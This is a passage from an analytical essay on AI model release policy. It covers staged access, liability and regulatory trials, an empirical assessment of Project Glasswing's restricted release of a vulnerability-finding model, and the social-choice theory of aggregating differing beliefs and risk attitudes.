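In *The Oracle's Gambit* the attacker stays one model generation behind until the window closes. Real attackers may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival's model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the value of the window depend on this. A defender gets an exclusive head start only if it has its protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer opens the model. If the first two events have a constant chance of happening each day, the probability of success is

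μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. In Commey's baseline, attackers need a little over a year on average. If defenders need six months on average, a window of 168 days gives them a 50% chance of being in time. If attackers need only three months, the chance falls to 31%.

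Both rates are in doubt for Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 disclosed flaws in open-source projects, of which maintainers had patched 97, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. By June, more than 80 security leaders were arguing that comparable capability already existed elsewhere. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that firms with access removed about twice as many latent flaws as firms without it, so at least some defenders moved quickly.

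Restriction also delays defenders outside the chosen group. In Commey's baseline, these defenders take 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, compared with 1.05 years for well-equipped attackers. Withholding the model therefore gives those attackers an advantage over defenders such as the volunteers who maintain a small software library. Immediate release would remove that advantage, but it would also give the model to opportunists who could never have found a substitute, and the developer could not take the weights back.

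Commey's measure of welfare includes these effects, along with the broad benefits of access, such as privacy and competition. With all of these included, controlled access, a defenders' window, open weights with safeguards and open weights with almost none are each best for some values of the inputs. How often each is best depends heavily on the range of values considered. The harm from a catastrophe is also an input to the model, so someone who thinks it would be much greater than the figure entered can get a different ranking while accepting everything else.

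### Giving defenders a reason to use the time

A head start helps defenders only if they use it. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies how to combine the length of the head start with liability, the share of the harm from a breach that the defender must pay for. In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in.

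Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it. Full liability gives the bank the strongest reason to search for flaws, but the attacker knows that flaws are disappearing and hurries to find one first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window reduces this problem because the bank can search while the attacker is still shut out. If the window is long enough, full liability is best.

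Delay also postpones the benefits of broader access. When those benefits are very large, the best policy may be a short window with partial liability, or no window at all. Depending on the numbers, the best combination can involve withholding, staged access or immediate release. Gans also finds that if AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more circumstances, but the window need not get longer.

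The model has only one bank, so the attacker has no other victims to turn to. In practice, an attacker who finds a large bank well defended may try a credit union that had no early access. If most attacks moved this way, the window would protect the bank partly by shifting harm to other people, and a total that included those people could favour wider early access or immediate release. If the flaws were in software that both institutions use, the bank's repairs would also protect the credit union, which would strengthen the case for the window.

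### A compulsory trial when beliefs differ

A developer may be more confident about its model than the regulator is. Suppose that in the illustrative table the regulator puts the chance of failure at 10% and the developer puts it at 2%. On the developer's figures, general release is worth 86 and limited release 77.6, so it prefers to skip the first stage. Making the developer liable for all the harm doesn't change this preference, because the 86 already counts all the harm, weighted by the developer's 2% estimate.

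*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this problem also makes ordinary taxes ineffective. A tax on general release would have to be above 8.4 points to change the decision of a developer whose estimate is 2%, and above 14.2 points for one whose estimate is 1%. The regulator cannot observe what developers believe, and if the tax depended on what they reported, they would exaggerate their worry to pay less.

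In the table, a tax above 20 points would deter every developer, which would amount to a ban. The regulator also cares how many people take part in the trial, but at any single tax rate per user, optimistic developers run larger trials than pessimistic ones. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose capping the number of first-stage users, after which the regulator either approves the model or orders its withdrawal. They assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, so all of them expand to the cap and the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs. When expected harm is low enough, the regulator skips the trial and allows full release.

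The size of the cap depends on how quickly a trial yields information. Adding users makes the trial more likely to yield information, but it also increases the harm if the AI model turns out to be dangerous. In the mathematical model, the chance of getting information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users, κ is the number at which information is certain, and α is below 1. If κ were a million and α one half, a trial with 10,000 users would have a 10% chance of yielding information. For a rare failure, κ might be the whole population.

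The argument also depends on being able to withdraw the AI model after the trial. If the first release is irreversible, information from the trial comes too late to use, and the best rule in the formal model is to permit releases whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. So the case for a compulsory trial applies to an AI model that the developer hosts, not to one whose weights the first users can copy.

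Guerreiro and colleagues calculate welfare using the regulator's beliefs. Their solution is therefore best if the regulator is right, and it ignores what the developer may know from building the model. If the true chance of failure in the table were 1%, a compulsory first stage would lose 14.2 points. They accept that liability works well when developers are much better informed and the disagreement is small. They also warn that large companies may come to influence the regulator, but their model does not include this danger. Such influence could turn the approval stage into a way of keeping competitors out.

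### Gradual adoption over decades

Option value can also be a reason to spread a technology slowly after its release. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine a planner who decides when each sector adopts a technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back.

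The planner compares the extra output from adopting now with the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance that the sector cannot go back, times the discounted loss if it can't. In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

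If the technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage is assumed to grow with the technology's power, and because a fast-growing technology is worth so much in the distant future that a few years' delay hardly matters. For a sector where the yearly damage would be three times output, the paper's formula gives an expected loss from a year of early use of 96% of a year's output at the slower growth rate and 525% at the faster one. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility and the prospect of learning more.

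In the model, the planner learns at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Gans (2024) considers the opposite case, in which learning comes from use. Some harms, such as misinformation or disruption to schools, are hard to assess without use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that if use is the only way to learn about such harms, the argument for delay becomes an argument for faster adoption, because society gets the benefits earlier and discovers the harms sooner. Guerreiro and colleagues add that Gans's result holds when adoption is reversible.

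Accounting for what people learn from use could reverse Acemoglu and Lensman's result, at least for a model that its developer can switch off. A reversal is less likely for open weights, or for harms that appear only when almost everyone uses the technology. Their welfare function also subtracts damage from output, dollar for dollar. They acknowledge that risk aversion could matter a great deal. It would probably slow adoption further, whereas counting lives that the technology could save in the meantime would speed it up.

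### Competition between developers

Landolt, Commey, Guerreiro and their colleagues each model a single developer. A developer with rivals may permanently lose customers while it waits, even though those customers lose little because a rival serves them. If the developer lost 60 points from limited release instead of 20 when all goes well, it would prefer general release at any chance of failure below 9.7%, even if it counted every point of harm. For the population as a whole, the threshold would still be about 3.4%, or lower if the rival's model were a good substitute.

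Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two developers in this position. The first to release gets more than half of the market, so each tries to release before the other, and both release earlier than is best for society. In Qi's analysis, a compulsory waiting period makes the problem worse. Developers have to freeze the AI system when they announce it, so they announce it sooner to keep their place in the queue, and the public gets a less finished system. A minimum quality standard avoids this, because a developer cannot meet it by announcing early.

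The result depends on two assumptions that do not fit every staged release. Qi assumes that the delay locks in the model's faults, but a developer can often keep repairing a model during a limited first stage. Qi also assumes that a better model always does less harm. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a model that is better at finding software flaws is also more useful to a criminal. The relevant standard for such a model would have to cover both its safeguards and other people's defences, and the developer controls only the safeguards.

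## What did Project Glasswing do for those with access and those without?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start. Selected organisations could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software, while everyone else had to wait. Public records show part of what followed.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and it could turn many flaws into working attacks. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It hoped to release models of that class once it had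 safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

### Who got the model

The twelve launch partners, all American, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Chinese and Russian companies could not join Project Glasswing. Anthropic did not serve either country, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies based elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that authoritarian governments can compel such firms to share data or help their intelligence services. Independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and often earn a bounty for each one, did not get the model either.

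European banks also had to wait for access. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. In May, Clubic's *Les USA veulent garder la main sur Claude Mythos* reported that the Swiss financial regulator had warned that giving wide access immediately could overwhelm the teams that respond to attacks. Clubic also reported that the White House was blocking Anthropic from extending access to about 70 more organisations, while the US National Security Agency already used the model.

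On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is a rough population-level calculation. It favours the most widely used software, so a small hospital that wrote its own system would be among the last to get access, however badly an attack would hurt its patients.

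### How much more the firms with access disclosed

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used all 177,104 software flaws disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. The treated group was the twelve launch partners plus IBM, which joined in May, and the main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms. Adding Russian firms made no difference because they had disclosed only ten flaws. Mosk measured how much more the treated firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' from the six months before the launch to the six months after. This gives the effect of access only if both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Their trends did not clearly differ before the launch, and the same test with a pretend launch date one year earlier found no effect.

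Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 flaws per firm each month on top of the usual 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more. The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 of the disclosed flaws per firm each month to finding 32.

Other comparisons give smaller increases. The Chinese firms lacked all of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the increase attributed to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. That may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. That comparison covers only two months of access, ending in May, because some of the 26 may have joined in June. The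 increase over the Chinese firms was also smaller at first, roughly 27% in the launch partners' first month and 68% in their second.

So access very probably raised disclosures, but the claim that it doubled them depends on how well the Chinese firms serve as a comparison group. They are much smaller than the firms with access, and two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40% of their flaws. Chinese law also requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. Mosk found no sign that disclosure practice in China changed around the launch, but could not rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of public databases.

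### Flaws found, flaws fixed and attacks

Vendors fixed the flaws that outsiders reported to them as quickly as before, and Mosk's data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, yet Mosk's records show no disclosures from it in April or May. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

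Disclosure also tells attackers where to look, so a surge of disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk found no evidence that it did. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the treated firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. The new flaws scored as high as the earlier ones on a standard measure of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, so the fall does not seem to be due to the new flaws looking harmless to attackers.

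The share may have fallen because firms disclosed more flaws, not because attackers exploited fewer. Before the launch, the treated firms disclosed about 342 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, or 1.9%. If the firms disclose two thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1% but nobody is safer. Mosk found no measurable change in the number exploited, and calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

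The number is also too small to show a moderate benefit. Mosk's estimate and standard error are consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The game in *The Oracle's Gambit* predicted that attacks would fall by about a fifth, which these data cannot test. A benefit might also take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed many of that summer's exploits before April.

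### Who gained and who lost

| Group | What researchers or Anthropic counted | What a total in dollars would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with access | 36 more disclosures per firm each month, with no slowdown in fixes | The cost of finding and fixing the flaws |
| Users of those firms' software | No clear change in the number of exploited flaws | Attacks prevented, and how many users installed the patches |
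| Outside researchers who had worked on that software | 57% fewer reports there, more elsewhere | Their lost or gained bounty income |
| Open-source maintainers | 75 of 530 serious reported flaws patched by 22 May | Their time, much of it unpaid |
| Chinese and Russian firms and their customers | No comparable rise in the Chinese firms' disclosures | Any attacks that moved to their products |
| People who wanted the model for other work | Nothing | What they would have done with it |

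The 57% figure comes from following 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. A researcher who had worked only on the treated firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. For researchers who had worked mostly on the treated firms' code, the drop was only about one flaw every two years, because most researchers report few. Some of the decline may have begun in 2025. Outside reports to the treated firms tripled, mostly because of newcomers, so the firms still needed outsiders.

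Established researchers were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether, but Mosk did not observe their earnings. A researcher who finds as many flaws as before may still lose income if the new ones pay less. Users of other vendors' software gained from the researchers' move. Mosk's comparison treats those vendors as unaffected, so if displaced researchers reported extra flaws in Chinese products, the effect on disclosures would look smaller than it was. If attackers also moved to Chinese products, the fall in the treated firms' share of exploited flaws would look larger than it was.

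To include the 470 extra disclosures a month in an expected-utility calculation, an evaluator would multiply the chance that attackers would have found and used each flaw by the damage they would have done. The evaluator would then subtract the cost of the repair and any harm to people who had not installed the patch when the flaw became public. Nobody has measured these quantities. If each attack would have cost $100 million and attackers would have used one in a thousand of the flaws, removing them is worth $47 million a month before costs. If attackers would have used one in 100,000, it is worth $470,000 a month.

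Even a correct total would not show who gains and who loses. A net benefit of $47 million could be a $50 million gain for the selected firms' customers and a $3 million loss for everyone else, or a $147 million gain and a $100 million loss. Ranking releases by the total alone means treating these cases as equally good, and whether they are depends on when gains and losses can be added across people.

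### Unequal protection

An evaluator can include some of the effects of inequality between countries in the total. If criminals attack a clinic through a Chinese router because the router's maker lacked access to the model, the damage counts like any other, wherever the clinic is. The evaluator can leave it out only by counting harm to a narrower population, such as people in the United States and its allies.

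It is harder to assign a value to one country's software being less secure because a foreign company will not sell it protection. People disagree about whether this is a harm. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so it would presumably count some of the gap as a benefit. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, though a private company set it. Someone might compare a programme that removes 470 flaws a month and excludes China with one that removes 300 and excludes nobody, and judge neither better. If removing 471 flaws instead of 470 would still not make the first one better in her view, the two programmes are incommensurable by the test of small improvements.

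Anthropic's power to choose who gets protection raises a similar difficulty. The company widened access during the year, first in August, when it let business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive findings and suggested patches but cannot instruct the model to build an attack. In October Anthropic opened a programme, with three levels of access, that security professionals could apply to join. These changes reduce the number of unprotected people, which an evaluator can count, but Anthropic and the US government still decide who qualifies. This loss of independence could matter even if nobody they turned away was attacked.

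### The general release that did not happen

Mosk compared firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, while attackers had no authorised access. General release would have given the model to many attackers and to the other large firms, except the Chinese ones, which Anthropic's terms would still have barred. The study therefore cannot show whether limited release was the better choice. General release might have helped small firms and volunteer maintainers more than it helped criminals, or it might have led to many more attacks.

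The public release of a similar model in June did not provide a test either. On 9 June Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone but sent cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. It kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model without that restriction, for Glasswing partners. The public therefore got most of the model's other benefits after nine weeks, but not unrestricted use of its hacking capabilities.

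OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that some people argue it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests without causing a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts regarded the cautious releases as marketing, and that existing public models could already carry out sophisticated attacks. If so, withholding Mythos Preview denied attackers less than Anthropic supposed. But GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at building exploits, scoring 40.7 on one test against 57.2 for Mythos Preview, and its public version restricted high-risk uses. Its launch is therefore weak evidence about the effects of releasing Mythos Preview without restrictions.

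Glasswing provides some evidence about the limited-release row of the illustrative table. For six months, limited release produced more repairs and no visible surge in attacks. Glasswing provides almost no evidence about the general-release row, including the −600 if safeguards fail, and a developer needs evidence about both rows to choose between the options.

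## Can one sum speak for people with different beliefs and different tolerance for risk?

An evaluator who subtracts other people's losses from the gains of Glasswing's customers assumes that different people's utilities can be added together. The best-known argument for this assumption is economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which applies only if everyone uses the same probabilities and ranks options by expected utility. People who argue about AI releases often disagree about the probabilities, and even if they agreed, some would not rank options by expected utility.

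### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among gambles meet the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that society's preferences do too. ("Society" here means whoever chooses on everyone's behalf.) He also assumed the ex ante Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society must be indifferent as well. If at least one person prefers the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, society must prefer the first. As Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain, it follows that the value of any gamble to society is

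a₁ × U₁ + a₂ × U₂ + … + aₙ × Uₙ + b

where each U is one person's expected utility, each a is a positive weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

A case with two people shows why. Suppose society assigns a value of 4 to a plan that gives Ann 10 points and Ben none, 6 to a plan that gives Ben 10 points and Ann none, and 0 to doing nothing. Tossing a coin to choose between the two plans gives each person 5 points in expectation. Society follows expected utility, so it values the coin toss at (4 + 6)/2 = 5. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the coin toss and a plan that gives each of them 5 points for sure, so by the Pareto principle society must value that plan at 5 too. Other mixtures fix the values of other plans in the same way, and all of these values fit the formula 0.4 × Ann's points + 0.6 × Ben's points.

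The theorem gives no reason why Ben's points should count for more than Ann's. Suppose that the illustrative table's payoffs for general release, +100 if the safeguards hold and −600 if they fail, are made up of 150 and −100 for programmers and −50 and −500 for pensioners. Programmers then expect to gain 125 points and pensioners to lose 95. With equal weights, general release scores 30 and withholding scores 0, but withholding scores higher if a pensioner's point counts for more than about 1.32 times as much as a programmer's. Harsanyi's assumptions allow either weighting. He later proposed choosing everyone's utility scale so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that nothing in the theorem justifies this.

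Amartya Sen also objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not measure welfare. If someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 to a sure $500, her utility function rises more with the second $500 than with the first. That only restates her choice and doesn't show that the second $500 would do her more good, which is what a total of everyone's welfare is supposed to measure. Mongin and Pivato reply that extra assumptions could connect these utilities to welfare, and that critics have shown only that the utilities might fail to measure it, not that they must.

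Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the sum ignores fairness. Suppose a developer can give early access to only one of two equally exposed hospitals, and that access is worth 1 point to either. Picking the first hospital and tossing a coin both have a total of 1, so they are equally good under Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. Diamond would say the coin toss is better because it gives the second hospital a chance. Harsanyi replied that everyone has already been through a "great lottery of life" that settled who they would be, so another lottery adds nothing. That reply would do little to satisfy a hospital in a country the developer does not serve. A defender of the theorem can also count being passed over without a chance as a harm in itself. The coin toss then has the higher total, but utilities must depend on how an outcome came about as well as what it was.

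Equal chances can also lead to less equal results. In an example that Mongin and Pivato discuss, Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compare a plan that gives one person 3 points and another person 1 with a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other nothing. The coin toss gives each person an expected 2 points but always leaves a wider gap. Someone who wants to narrow the final gap will usually spend more on preventing pandemics and terrorist attacks, which pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people very badly. Much of the harm that people fear from AI misuse is of this kind.

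### An optimist and a pessimist

Suppose two people accept every payoff in the illustrative table but disagree about the chance that the safeguards fail.

| Whose estimate | Chance of failure | General release | Limited release first | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2% | 86 | 77.6 | 0 |
| Pessimist | 70% | −390 | −4 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 36% | −152 | 36.8 | 0 |

The optimist favours general release and the pessimist narrowly favours withholding. On the average of their estimates, limited release wins comfortably, although it is neither person's first choice. It also wins with unequal weights, as long as the pessimist's estimate gets between about 2% and 95% of the weight and the optimist cannot go ahead alone.

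Averaging works here because the two people agree about how good or bad each outcome would be. If they disagree about that as well, there may be no consistent way to combine their views. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved another, closer to Harsanyi's theorem, in 1995. Mongin showed that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, society cannot follow expected utility and also respect ex ante Pareto. (The proof assumes that they agree about at least one pair of options.)

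Mongin and Pivato sketch the reason using a case with two states of the world, such as safeguards that hold and safeguards that fail. A weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities contains four products, because each person's probability is multiplied by that person's utility in each state. Society's expected utility contains only two, because society has one probability for each state and one utility for each outcome. The four products reduce to two for every possible plan only in special cases. If Ann and Ben share the same probabilities, society can add their utilities first, which gives Harsanyi's theorem. If they share the same utilities, society can average their probabilities first, as in the table. Otherwise, society has to give one of them no weight, which the Pareto principle forbids.

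The conflict remains even if we replace expected utility with a looser theory, as long as that theory keeps *statewise dominance*, the rule that an option is better if its outcome is better in every state of the world. Letting people leave some options unranked doesn't remove the conflict either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that one version of the Pareto principle conflicts with respect for people's tastes even when everyone has the same range of beliefs.

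### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) argues that the Pareto principle is at fault. In its example, two men agree to fight a duel. Each gives a value of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, so both prefer to fight. But only one can win, and their utilities will then add up to 1 − 5 = −4. A society that adds these utilities must oppose the duel whatever probabilities it uses, even though ex ante Pareto requires it to favour the duel because both men do.

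The gentlemen agree only because their opposing beliefs about who will win cancel out their opposing preferences about who should win. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that society has no duty to follow it. Similarly, two rival banks might both welcome the general release of a model that finds software flaws, each convinced that its own defences are better and that criminals will ruin the other. A developer would be wrong to cite their joint support as proof of a social benefit.

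An option can be good even when the unanimity behind it is spurious. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a plan leads one person to gain 20 points and another to lose 10, and the state of the world determines which of them gains. Each thinks the state that favours him is 60% likely, so each expects to gain 8 points. They can't both be right, but the plan produces a total gain of 10 points in either state. A society that adds utilities would therefore favour it even if both people had opposed it.

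Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to options where everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. They prove that society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of individual probabilities. Further conditions make all the weights positive, but the theorem does not determine their values. If the weights are equal, society opposes the duel and puts the chance of failure in the table at 36%.

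Another example from Mongin and Pivato, applied here to a release, shows that an average can be badly wrong if people have different evidence. Suppose a model behaves oddly and there are three possible causes. Two are harmless and have a 49% probability each. The third has a 2% probability and would make general release a disaster. One test team rules out the first harmless cause, and another team rules out the second. Each team now puts the chance of disaster at about 4% (0.02/0.51), and so does the average. But their combined evidence leaves only the dangerous cause. The restricted Pareto principle also wrongly supports release, because both teams favour it and assign the same 96% probability to a good outcome.

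People should therefore share their evidence before anyone averages their estimates. Some disagreement will remain, as it did among the experts in the malware pilot by Murray and colleagues.

### Tolerance for risk

The official who accepted a 10% chance of failure but weighted it as though it were 20% was applying risk-weighted expected utility. As Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains the theory, a person has utilities, probabilities and also a weighting function, r, which describes how far she will accept a worse outcome in bad cases for the sake of a better one in good cases. She ranks the outcomes of an option from worst to best and computes

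u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

where u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome and each p is the probability of getting at least the outcome with the same number. She starts with what she is sure to get and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r. The function has to give 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

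A cautious person might square the probabilities, so that r(p) = p². For her,

general release = −600 + 0.9² × 700 = −33

limited release = −40 + 0.9² × 120 = 57.2

and withholding is 0. She ranks withholding above general release, while an expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs ranks general release above withholding, 30 to 0. A bold person might use the square root instead, which gives about 64 for general release and 74 for limited release. All three put limited release first, so they could agree on a staged release without agreeing about risk. They would disagree if the only choice were between general release and withholding.

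Buchak defends her view by arguing that knowing how good and how likely each outcome is does not settle how to combine them. One way is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results, but she sees no reason to privilege it. The drawback is that anyone with a curved weighting function must sometimes violate the independence axiom. Buchak also thinks some consistent attitudes are unreasonable. For example, a person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be perfectly consistent but gives too much importance to the worst case.

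### Telling caution from pessimism

The cautious person's scores in the table match those of an expected-utility maximiser who puts the chance of failure at 19%, because 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. We therefore cannot tell from their choices among the three options which one is cautious and which is pessimistic.

A bet would distinguish the pessimist from the cautious person. Suppose someone offers each of them 100 points if the safeguards fail. The offer is worth 19 points to the pessimist but only 0.1² × 100 = 1 point to the cautious person, because she gives little weight to any unlikely gain, even one that comes from the safeguards failing.

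A poll that asks whether AI is too dangerous, or is developing too fast, cannot tell these two people apart. A more informative question would ask for the highest chance of failure at which a respondent would accept general release instead of withholding. With the payoffs in the table, an expected-utility maximiser would answer 14.3%, someone who squares probabilities 7.4%, and someone who takes square roots 26.5%. These answers depend on how bad the respondent thinks failure would be, but not on how likely she thinks it is. An expected-utility maximiser who put the loss at 1,200 points instead of 600 would answer 7.7%, almost the same as someone who squares probabilities and puts it at 600. So a survey of acceptable AI risk would have to describe the possible harm in detail and also ask about gambles unrelated to AI.

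The choices that Allais made famous suggest that many people do not follow expected utility. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) describes a version with larger sums. Someone who squares probabilities can have both of the usual preferences in that version, for example if her utility is the square root of the money. But these choices have exact odds and affect only the chooser, so they are weak evidence about how much AI risk people would accept for themselves and others.

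### When everyone refuses the higher total

Even if people have the same beliefs and the same attitude to risk, respecting that attitude can conflict with raising the total. Mogensen considers two people who can each have 5 points for sure, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. If both weight a gain by the square of its probability, the coin toss is worth 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each, so both refuse it. But the total is 11 however the coin lands, and only 10 if they refuse.

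The same conflict could arise over a release that leads to fraud. Suppose a model would bring a million people 1 point each, and criminals would use it to take 600 points each from 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The total is certain to be 1,000,000 − 600,000 = 400,000 points. But each person faces a 0.1% chance of ending up with −599, and someone who squares the probability of the better outcome values that gamble at −599 + 0.999² × 600, or about −0.2. If everyone valued gambles this way, they would all reject a release with a guaranteed net benefit.

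Insurance would resolve the conflict here. If everyone contributed 0.6 points to a fund that compensated the victims in full, each person would have 0.4 points for sure, and even the most cautious would accept. Insurance would not work if the harm were death, or if nobody could identify the victims. The conflict also disappears when a failure would harm everyone equally and everyone has the same attitude to risk, because society can then apply that attitude to the total.

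Someone who rejects adding up welfare might dismiss these cases, but another example from Mogensen does not rely on addition. Afryea and Beom-seok both square their probabilities and have the Allais preferences. What they get depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1 million |
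| F | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F. It gives Afryea a sure $1 million instead of a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, and it gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay out the same sums, and the only possible difference is who gets them. An impartial society must regard the two results as equally good for every ticket, so it has no reason based on outcomes to prefer F.

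Blessenohl showed in 2020 that theories that let people have different attitudes to risk face a general conflict of this kind. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, draws a different lesson from it. He compares two medicines for two patients. The first fully cures one of them, depending on a coin toss, and so scores (10, 0) or (0, 10). The second partly cures both and scores (5, 5). Ex ante Pareto favours the first medicine if both patients love risk and the second if both dislike it. By dominance, society must then rank (10, 0) above (5, 5) in the first case and below it in the second, although nobody's welfare has changed. Cibinel concludes that if society should defer to the patients, welfare cannot be all that matters. All the patients in his argument have the same evidence, so it does not address differences of belief.

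Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a related conflict in judging how well off individuals are. No ranking can satisfy three principles at once: statewise dominance, respect for each person's own ranking of gambles, and the idea that attitudes to risk are irrelevant when there is no risk. If attitudes to risk make no difference to how well off anyone is in any possible outcome, dominance implies that they make no difference beforehand either, which conflicts with respecting each person's own ranking of gambles.

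Each way out has a cost:

- *Overrule people's attitudes to risk.* Society can rank gambles by expected total welfare and accept that it will sometimes override a unanimous refusal. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this reasonable in principle, but it can greatly overstate how well off a very cautious person is when she faces a large risk.
- *Give up dominance.* Society can judge each gamble by the sure amount that the person would accept in its place. Suppose a cautious person will earn either $10,000 or $40,000, with equal chances, and a risk-neutral person will earn either $9,000 or $37,000. The cautious person will earn more in both states. But if her utility is the square root of her income, her gamble is worth $22,500 to her, while the risk-neutral person's is worth $23,000 to him. By this standard, a programme that made people less cautious could be worthwhile even if it was certain to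 leave them poorer.
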